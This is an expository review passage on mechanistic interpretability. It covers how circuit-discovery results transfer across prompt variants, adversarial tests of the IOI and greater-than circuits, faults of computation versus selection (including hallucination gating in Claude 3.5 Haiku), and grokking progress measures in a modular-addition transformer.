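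The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In one addition pair in Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two didn't cover sums of three, perhaps only because longer sums need more of the same mechanism.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

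Makou and colleagues show that the opposite mistake is also possible. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. All the words are random, so researchers can use rare or common words without changing the rule.

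The researchers chose words from four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They found the circuits with ACDC, which goes through the model's edges and removes each one whose ablation hardly changes the output. Using three independent sets of prompts for each condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

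The circuits differed by word frequency. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger, and in all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands. But the effect of frequency was small compared with the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

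To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition they came from and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original condition. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The edges that seemed specific to rare or common words were therefore useful across conditions. They were also unstable, since only 1% or 2% appeared in all three searches for their condition.

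The researchers attribute this to the model having several routes for the same signal, not all of which are necessary. ACDC has to keep some and drop others, and a slight change in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. The researchers call the result phantom specialization.

The edges still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in their own condition. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage was as large as 7 points in some models, though not statistically significant. The evidence against strong specialisation is therefore better than the evidence against weak specialisation.

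In another test, the researchers took the whole residual stream at the end of one prompt and inserted it into the run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. This is weaker evidence than it may seem because the results came from late layers, including the last layer in two of the four models. By then the stream largely contains the answer, so inserting it would transfer the answer however the model had computed it.

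The researchers also repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". A circuit's advantage on its own frequency band was at most 1.9 points and was statistically reliable in only one of the five models.

### What to keep when testing a circuit

These comparisons also depend on which connections researchers leave intact. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to a later MLP block. An edge-level evaluation gives head A's clean output to that block alone, whereas a source-level evaluation gives it to every later component that reads from head A, including through edges the search rejected. Source-level evaluation therefore tests a much larger subgraph than the one the search found.

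Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions at both the edge level and the source level. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level. The gap was at least 22 points in every model. Although these figures are for the common edges rather than complete circuits, they show how a source-level test can make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. Such a test can also hide a real difference between two circuits by restoring the edges that one of them lacks.

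### A control with two known mechanisms

Failing to find functional differences would mean little if the tests couldn't detect them, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt specified the rule. One rule required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, while the other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

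Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers ablated the attention heads and the MLP blocks in the last three of the four layers. In six models, ablating the heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks had the opposite effect. The two rules therefore depended on different parts of those six models.

The search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule worked equally well on each other's prompts and had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas most of the benefit transferred in the copying task. This is good evidence that the method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms that share most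 of their components, because the researchers kept only the models in which the separation was clear.

### Reconciling the two results

The two studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence completion pairs transferred in both directions. The pairs that failed in both directions all came from IOI and entity binding, where the variants changed things such as the number of people or the position of the queried item. Varying word frequency changes the prompts much less, because they all keep the same layout.

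It follows that researchers can't infer different mechanisms from different edges, or a single mechanism from a single faithful circuit. The amount of overlap doesn't settle the matter either. Rai and colleagues' pairs had a median Jaccard index of 0.54 when both circuits transferred and 0.55 when only one did. Even the pairs where neither transferred had an index of 0.45, which is higher than the 0.37 for the largely interchangeable circuits in Makou and colleagues' largest model. (The studies used different search methods and circuit sizes, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

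Transfer in both directions is better evidence, but one-way transfer is ambiguous. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on prompts with more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on prompts with rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so that explanation doesn't directly apply to their 86 one-way pairs. But a harder variant could still need more edges than the fixed size allows.

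Repeated searches on the same variant would make both kinds of result easier to interpret. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't measure how much a circuit changes when the search is rerun on new prompts. Makou and colleagues did repeat their searches, and they recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

### Prompt families and digit lengths

Two other studies found that circuits vary within a task. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fall into groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depend mainly on whether the repeated name comes first or second at the start of the sentence. In Pythia, the wording matters more.

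They also found that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, one of the name mover heads, can respond to different incoming signals. The same head still does the copying, but the signals that determine which name it copies can change. Comparing which heads belong to each circuit would miss this. Makou and colleagues' tests might miss it too, because they didn't cover separate token positions or features inside a component. Franco and colleagues, as they point out, didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on another group's prompts.

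In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared circuits for addition in Gemma 2 2B. The two numbers each had one to eight digits, giving 64 combinations of lengths. Sun scored every edge by how much ablating it changed performance, rather than choosing some edges and rejecting the rest. He called this a soft circuit, and compared soft circuits by how similarly they ranked the edges.

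At a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, the 64 combinations formed about five families, such as sums of numbers with equal lengths and sums in which the first number is longer. The number of families depends on the threshold, with only one at 0.4, but the families do correspond to differences in accuracy. Accuracy could differ by more than 20% between two combinations with the same lengths in the opposite order, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Sun takes this as a sign that the model hasn't fully learned that addition is commutative.

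The accuracy gap supports that conclusion independently of the circuits, which could differ for a simpler reason. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and Sun's edge scores concern the next token. When the model adds an eight-digit number to a two-digit one, the first digit of the answer is nearly always the first digit of the longer number, so the model has to get it from a different place depending on which number is longer. Testing each family's circuit on the other families' sums would help show whether the model adds them differently or only finds the digits in different places.

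### Grouping examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping a dataset's examples before looking for circuits. Instead of averaging each edge's scores over the whole dataset, they use the scores from each example to sort the examples:

1. For each example, they keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
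2. They compress these records to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis.
3. They use a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to put examples with similar records together.
4. They run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, each with examples from only one task. The circuits from the IOI groups worked on IOI but had near-zero faithfulness on sequence completion, and the reverse was true of the circuits from the other groups. When the researchers split the mixture at random, every group contained both tasks, and its circuit worked on both.

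Grouping examples of a single task is harder. For the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, the method put most examples of the two variants into different groups. The circuits found from these groups clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For pairs where at least one circuit transferred, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

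The researchers also told the method how many groups to make in these single-task tests, because the automatic criterion produced too many. Someone with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which researchers still have to test by checking which examples each circuit explains.

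## Test prompts where the circuit should fail or should not be used

Transfer tests like those of Rai and colleagues vary the prompt and check whether the circuit still works. In a more demanding test, researchers find a prompt on which the circuit's supposed algorithm must fail or give a wrong answer, then compare this prediction with the answers of the full model and the circuit. If the model fails as predicted, the claim that it uses this algorithm gains support. If the model succeeds, the algorithm is at best an incomplete description of what the model does. If the circuit and the model disagree, the circuit is missing something that the model uses on that prompt.

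### Repeating both names

The IOI algorithm removes the name that occurs twice and outputs the other, so it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues wrote such prompts by inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" into the middle of an ordinary prompt. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

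The extra sentence might have made the task harder whichever name it contained. The researchers tested this with a control set in which that sentence repeated "John" instead of "Mary". The model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time on this set, so the errors come from repeating the right name.

The algorithm correctly predicts that repeating "Mary" will hurt performance, but it overestimates the effect. A model that removed both names would have no basis for choosing between them and should be wrong about half the time. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens on these prompts. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which can't happen in ordinary IOI sentences. They tested only the full model, not the circuit.

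Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both. They generated 200 prompts of each of three types:

- Base IOI is the ordinary prompt, with "Mary" once and "John" twice.
- DoubleIO adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice.
- TripleIO adds "Mary sat on a bench" as well, so "Mary" occurs three times.

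The right answer is always "Mary". The table shows the average logit difference for the model and for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Faithfulness is the plain ratio of these two averages.

| | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Original circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model does worse with each extra "Mary" but still favours the right name. A logit difference of 2.118 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability, and 1.227 gives it about 77%. The circuit does slightly better on TripleIO than on ordinary prompts, although the algorithm it is supposed to carry out cannot produce the right answer. Nainani and colleagues had expected the circuit to answer "John" on TripleIO prompts, because "Mary" is the most repeated name.

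### How the ablation gives the circuit the answer

A circuit that solves prompts its own algorithm can't solve must be getting help from somewhere. Nainani and colleagues traced the help to the way researchers test the circuit, and called the effect S2 hacking. S2 is the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". It works as follows:

1. In ordinary IOI prompts, "John" is the only repeated name. The original circuit therefore includes paths into the duplicate token and induction heads from the second "John" but from no other word.
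2. To test the circuit on a DoubleIO prompt, the researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. This includes the paths from the second "Mary" into those same heads.
3. The heads can now detect only one repeated name, "John".
4. The S-inhibition heads pass on this signal alone and steer the name mover heads away from "John".
5. The name mover heads copy "Mary".

The circuit would do this however often "Mary" was repeated, because the list of permitted paths already determines the choice between the two repeated names. The list does no harm on ordinary prompts, so the original tests couldn't have revealed the problem. An ablation that ignored token positions, like some that Miller and colleagues compared, would keep the heads intact at the second "Mary" too, so it would probably not produce the effect.

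Individual heads show the effect. For each head, the researchers divided its attention to the token that leads to the right answer by its attention to the token that leads to the wrong one. In the full model, this ratio is close to 1 for duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6, so these heads attend about equally to the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, all four attend more to the second "John", and the ratio for head 8.6 is above 2. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the full model still usually answers "Mary".

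Nainani and colleagues also report that most heads in the circuit attend to nearly the same positions on the new prompts as on ordinary ones. They take this as a sign that the heads keep their functions. This is weak evidence, because the ablation hides the second "Mary" from the early heads, so the later heads receive nearly the same signal as before.

### The circuits for the new prompts

To see how the full model handles the new prompts, the researchers restored some of the paths they had ablated. For DoubleIO, they added 10 edges by restoring the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, and the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.722 to 1.621, or 77% of the model's. For TripleIO, adding 10 more edges from the third "Mary" brought the circuit's logit difference to 0.974, or 79% of the model's. This is better evidence for S2 hacking than the attention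 patterns are, because the circuit's unexpected advantage disappears once the heads can receive a signal from every repeated name.

The added edges carry a signal that suppresses the right answer. The same signal affects the model, so including these edges makes the circuit a better explanation of the model's behaviour, even though it does worse at the task.

Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original circuit. Those edges make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit's 120 edges and 85% of the TripleIO circuit's 130. High overlap was expected, since the researchers built both circuits by adding to the original. But they also ran path patching on the new prompts, and the same name mover and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. No other head seemed important enough to add. Both new circuits still fall more than 20% short of the model, so they are incomplete.

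The researchers also asked how the model chooses between two repeated names. It does better when "Mary" comes before "John" at the start of the sentence. Previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and they propose that the choice happens at this head. They leave a fuller test to future work.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the heads, which the model evidently uses on all three types of prompt, but not for the original list of edges, which misrepresents the model whenever both names are repeated. The three-step algorithm also needs changing. If every repeated name sends its own suppressing signal and the signals compete, each extra "Mary" should lower the logit difference without necessarily reversing it. This version fits the results, but it was written with them in view, so it still needs to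 be tested on a new prediction, such as the effect of a third "John".

### What a misplaced circuit still explains

On DoubleIO prompts, the model uses the circuit for its proper task, but the input is confusing. The greater-than circuit is a different case, because GPT-2 small also uses it to predict when a war *started*, given the year it ended, and the output is wrong. One could take this as a failure of the explanation, since a greater-than circuit should not be used for that task.

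Explaining an output means identifying what produced it, whereas whether the output is right depends on the task, which people define. Suppose a circuit computes X and the model uses it where the task requires Y. If the circuit alone reproduces the wrong answers, and disabling it removes them, then it explains those answers in the same way that it explains the right ones elsewhere, although it would be false to claim that the circuit computes Y.

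Misplaced use can even count in favour of the explanation, if researchers predict it before they look. By Bayes' theorem, observing an error multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(error | claim true) / P(error | claim false)

Suppose a particular error has an 80% chance of occurring if a claim about a circuit is true, and a 10% chance if the alternatives are true. Observing the error then makes the odds of the claim eight times higher. If the researchers would have accepted any result as compatible with the claim, the odds don't change and the error is not evidence for it.

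Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found their adversarial prompts without knowing the circuit. That alone doesn't weaken the evidence, but a model that favoured the rarer name through a different mechanism would make the same errors. The errors are therefore good evidence that GPT-2 small relies on repetition, but weak evidence that these particular heads are responsible. Nainani and colleagues provide evidence about the heads by using path patching on such prompts.

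If the greater-than circuit also produces the wrong answers on the start-year prompts, the probabilities should jump just after YY and fall off some 15 to 20 years later, as they do on the original sentences. This prediction is suitably specific because a vague tendency to prefer large numbers would not produce that pattern.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested such predictions more broadly, on symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. One of their methods predicts whether an answer will be right or wrong by checking whether the model's activations contain the key variables of a known mechanism. On prompts unlike those used to develop the predictors, their methods did better than ones based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

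### Faulty computation and faulty selection

A model can give a wrong answer in two ways. In a fault of computation, it uses the appropriate circuit with the right inputs, but the circuit produces the wrong result. In a fault of selection, it uses a working circuit on a prompt where the circuit doesn't apply, or fails to use it on one where it does. For example, a calculator that adds when someone presses the multiplication key has a fault of selection, even if its adder works perfectly.

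To distinguish them, researchers can supply the signal that seems to be missing and see whether the rest of the circuit then works. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did this in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. In their Colored Objects task, the prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it is right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

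The model does IOI almost perfectly. IOI and Colored Objects share 25 of 32 important heads (78%). The three inhibition heads from the IOI circuit are also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, so their signal doesn't favour the right colour. A negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, attends mostly to the first token of the prompt.

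Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

The researchers had to know the wrong colours to direct the heads to them, so the 93.7% doesn't measure what the model could do unaided. Some of the gain is also trivial, because a head that suppresses whatever it attends to will help when pointed at the wrong answers. The effect on the copying heads, which come after the inhibition heads, is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit. The later part of the circuit therefore works in Colored Objects once it gets the right signal, and many of the errors arise earlier. Merullo and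 colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns isn't available early enough for the inhibition heads to use.

Researchers can also separate the two faults by measuring how strongly a model uses a circuit on each prompt. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

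For each model, the researchers took the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for sums written in digits and called them the numeric circuit. They scored each unit by how much it contributed to the model's preference between its own answer to a sum and its own answer to the same sum with plus and minus swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. The scoring doesn't require correct answers, so it also works in formats where the model is usually wrong. An item's loading is the total score of the numeric circuit's units on that item.

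The models almost never got a verbal sum right when the loading was low, and they did better but could still fail when it was high. Low loading suggests that the model didn't select the circuit, while a wrong answer with high loading suggests a problem in the computation or in the numbers it received. These faults can be hard to tell apart, because a model that fails to turn "quarantaquattro" into 44 may also show low loading. De Varda and colleagues also say that they measure which units a model uses and can't infer the procedure those units carry out.

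Circuits found on numeric problems that a model couldn't solve did not predict its accuracy in other formats. Researchers therefore needed a format in which the model succeeded before they could use the method to study its failures in the others.

### When misplaced use undermines a claim

When a model uses a circuit on prompts where it shouldn't, this doesn't refute a carefully limited claim about the circuit, but it can refute a broader one. The start-year errors, for example, refute the claim that GPT-2 small has a general mechanism for greater-than. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example from subject-verb agreement, in which a circuit encouraged plural verbs on the prompt where it was found but made the model favour singular verbs when patched into the run on another prompt. The paper doesn't report how common such reversals are, but one is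 enough to show that a circuit can encourage plural verbs on one prompt without doing so in general.

A claim that a circuit explains a specific behaviour is also uninformative if the circuit matters just as much on unrelated prompts. For example, the greater-than circuit should matter less on prompts about the capitals of countries than on prompts about start years. Otherwise the researchers may have found components that the model uses for everything, as with the component circuits whose specificity gaps were close to zero. Testing this requires a control set of unrelated prompts and a causal measure, because a component can be active without affecting the answer.

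Disagreement between the circuit and the model is more serious. On TripleIO prompts, the original IOI circuit has more than twice the model's logit difference, so it can't explain why the model does badly there. The greater-than circuit does agree with the model on the start-year prompts. Researchers should therefore measure faithfulness on the misplaced prompts before saying the model is overusing a circuit.

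Lastly, researchers can protect any claim by narrowing its scope after each failure. It is fine to find a boundary and report it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit for subject-verb agreement on altered versions of a sentence template in which a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. The circuit was sufficient for most of the alterations, with scores of 81% to 88% compared with 83% for the original template, and it also worked with new subjects and verbs. It failed when an adverb followed the second noun. This exception makes the claim more precise, and anyone can check it on new adverbs. But if researchers narrow the scope after every failure and can never predict where the next one will be, the claim ends up as a list of the prompts on which the circuit happened to work.

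### The missing trigger

Hanna and colleagues can say what the greater-than circuit does once GPT-2 small uses it, but not what makes the model use it. A critic could object that no output would count against their explanation. If the model gives a larger number, it used the circuit. If it gives a larger number where a smaller one is needed, it used the circuit in the wrong place. If it repeats YY, as it does after "17YY is smaller than 17", it didn't use the circuit. The critic would add that no one could have predicted which of the three would happen, and conclude that an explanation that doesn't say what triggers the circuit is incomplete and perhaps untestable.

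A claim about what happens when a model uses a circuit is incomplete, but it can still be tested. Researchers can check whether the model is using the circuit without looking at its answer, either by patching or with a measure like de Varda and colleagues' loading. The claim is then that whenever the model relies on this circuit, later years become more likely. It would be false if patching showed heavy reliance on the circuit and the model still predicted earlier years, or if the model still preferred later years after researchers disabled the circuit and any backups. The claim is untestable if researchers infer use of the circuit from the answer alone.

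Scientists in other fields also commonly explain how a part works without explaining what triggers it. Physiologists can explain how a muscle contracts without knowing why a particular nerve fired, and their explanation applies to involuntary twitches as well as deliberate movements.

However, the critic is right that without knowing the trigger, nobody can predict which new prompts will activate the circuit, so users can't rely on the claim to decide when to trust the model's answers. A paper that presents a circuit as the explanation of how a model handles a whole kind of problem should also explain what triggers the circuit. The network computes the trigger too, so researchers can look for the circuit that does this.

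### Addition in unexpected places

Most of these examples come from small models on artificial tasks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, the same kind of replacement network as in Goodfire's study of greater-than, but with 30 million features.

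On the sum 36 + 59, one of the features responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The researchers looked for other texts on which it was active, and many of them didn't look like arithmetic:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted about 39 minutes. One began at minute 6, so the next number was 45.
- In a list of scientific references, the feature was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

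In the citation prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

Inputs that look unrelated may still need the same computation, so researchers have to choose a control set with care. Someone who saw only that an "addition feature" was active on a bibliography, for example, might wrongly conclude that it wasn't specific to addition. The researchers say that there is *often* a reason to add 6 and 9 where the feature is active, but they don't say how often there isn't. Their examples are good evidence of reuse, but they don't show how often the model adds where it shouldn't.

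This account also doesn't explain what triggers the addition circuit. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "must first figure out that addition is appropriate", and leave how it does so to future work. They found part of the answer for the expression (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but other features that represent the type of expression help route the 9 into the multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27.

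### A familiar name and an unknown answer

The same study contains a clear case of faulty selection, and here the researchers identified part of the trigger. No known athlete is called Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this response, and they seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. For Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

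When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them strongly enough. The model declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. None of the "known answer" features were active in that case, and switching them on made the model invent a paper.

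The mechanism seems to work as it does for Jordan. It suppresses the refusal because the name is familiar, but the question requires knowledge of the person's papers. For the part of the model that produces answers, this is a fault of selection, since it ran when the model should have declined. The gate is faulty if it is labelled a detector of known answers, but not if it is labelled a detector of familiar names. If the second label is right, false answers should be especially common for obscure questions about famous people, and researchers could test this.

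The evidence is limited because the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their case studies from the prompts where their method gives them satisfying insight, which are about a quarter of those they try.

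Kazei's later study, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), found a similar separation between the gate and the knowledge in small open models. Kazei altered the activations of Qwen3-1.7B just before it began to answer. Pushing them in one direction made most of the model's false answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the activations worked equally well, so the push seems to control how the answer starts. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left the correct answers intact.

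The trigger for refusals in Qwen3-1.7B also differs from their purpose. All 147 questions it refused were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these questions mention a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused. Kazei concludes that the refusals depend on cues about the date rather than on whether the model is uncertain.

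Training doesn't easily correct this kind of fault. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes attempts to fine-tune models to refuse when they would otherwise make something up. On test questions where the false answer drew on what the model had learned about the subject, the tuned model refused only 33% of the time. The researchers explain that the activations behind such answers vary from subject to subject, so the model has no common pattern to learn from.

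## Computations a model can perform but does not use

When researchers attribute a wrong answer to faulty selection, they assume the model has a working circuit that it failed to use. That assumption needs separate evidence, because patching and ablation do not detect a component that works but has no effect on the output.

### Performing and using

A part of the model performs a computation if it outputs the right result whenever its inputs contain the right operands. The model uses that part on a given prompt if the model's answer depends on the part's output. These properties are separate, and the greater-than prompts illustrate every combination.

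| Performs the computation? | Used on this prompt? | Example | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | MLPs 9 to 11, on "The war lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17" | Change the start year and check that the part favours different answers, then patch the part and check that the model's answer changes |
| Yes, provisionally | No | MLPs 9 to 11, on "17YY is smaller than 17" | Show that patching the part has no effect, then supply its input and see whether it makes the comparison |
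| No | Yes | The attention heads that carry YY, on the war sentence | Patch the heads, then look at what they output |
| No | No | A part that would compute "less than", on "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | No single test can prove absence, but failed searches and failed repairs make it likelier |

Misplaced use counts as both performed and used, since neither property requires the answer to be right for the task.

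A model can depend on a component that doesn't perform the task's main computation. Its answer depends heavily on the attention heads, for example, but they only carry the start year to the MLPs and don't make the comparison. Likewise, the components that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found in the circuits of unrelated tasks can matter to a task without performing the computation specific to it.

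The entry for "17YY is smaller than 17" is provisional because Hanna and colleagues showed only that GPT-2 small relies on other components for that prompt. They describe the prompt as solvable with the greater-than circuit, but they didn't activate the circuit and show that it gives the right answer. One could test this by inserting the heads' outputs from a sentence about a war that began in 1740 into "1760 is smaller than 17". If the MLPs still work in that context, the years after 40 should become more likely. Because the two years differ, this would show that the answer follows the inserted signal and not the number in the prompt.

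A model can also use a circuit to varying degrees. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 lists of random four-digit numbers from the same century, where any continuation is acceptable. After short lists, the model mostly continued with a number above the last one, and they found through patching that the greater-than circuit was behind this behaviour too. The preference faded smoothly as the lists got longer and was gone by 20 numbers. The model seems to use the circuit by default on short lists and to rely on it less as evidence against an upward trend accumulates, although only the change in its answers is certain.

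### A circuit that forms before the answers improve

The best evidence that a network can contain a computation that can't be seen in its answers comes from a very small model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

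The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Test accuracy then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights and activations:

1. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency.
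2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores for five key frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores well on all five frequencies.

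The evidence that the network performs this computation is unusually strong. The researchers replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas built from these sines and cosines, and accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, the loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are) fell by 70%.

The researchers then applied the same ablations to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss, the loss with only the key frequencies kept, measures how well the circuit performs the computation alone. Excluded loss, the loss on the training pairs with only the key frequencies removed, shows whether the network uses the circuit. If this loss rises, the network has come to rely on the circuit for those pairs.

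| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit improves and the network relies on it more and more for the training pairs, but the network still answers the test pairs poorly. Someone who looked only at test accuracy would conclude that the network had just memorised its training data.

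The circuit also contributes to the answers on the test pairs, because the same weights process every pair. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, "noise" from the memorised solution overwhelms the general one until late in training. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the general circuit solves the task with smaller weights, so the network gradually loses the memorised solution.

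In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory of competition between the two circuits. They couldn't measure each circuit's strength directly, so they used the logit each gave the right answer. They used the theory to predict two new behaviours, and confirmed both. A network that has grokked can lose its accuracy on test pairs again (ungrokking), and some networks generalise late but only partly (semi-grokking). These successful predictions are better evidence for the competition than a good fit to the original training run.

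The method has limits as evidence of a hidden ability. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for only because the network eventually succeeded. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A researcher at epoch 5,000 wouldn't have had the finished mechanism, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump in accuracy will come. A falling restricted loss also means only that the isolated circuit is improving, not that it already gets most answers right.

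Finding a stable set of components early in training is much weaker evidence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* followed OLMo-2 1B through training. The circuits for different prompts overlapped most within the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on most tasks was still near chance, and the overlap then declined. Without knowing what those early components compute, one can't say that they were performing the tasks.

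### Results that come too late

In a transformer, a layer can't use anything that a later layer computes at the same point in the text. A model could therefore compute a result and still fail because the layer that would use it has already run.

Merullo and colleagues suspected this when they asked why GPT-2 Medium couldn't direct its inhibition heads to the wrong colours by itself in the Colored Objects task. Three other heads, called content gatherers, carry information about the object from the question to the end of the prompt. Blocking this information lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while blocking random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. So nearly all of the model's accuracy above guessing depends on the content gatherers.

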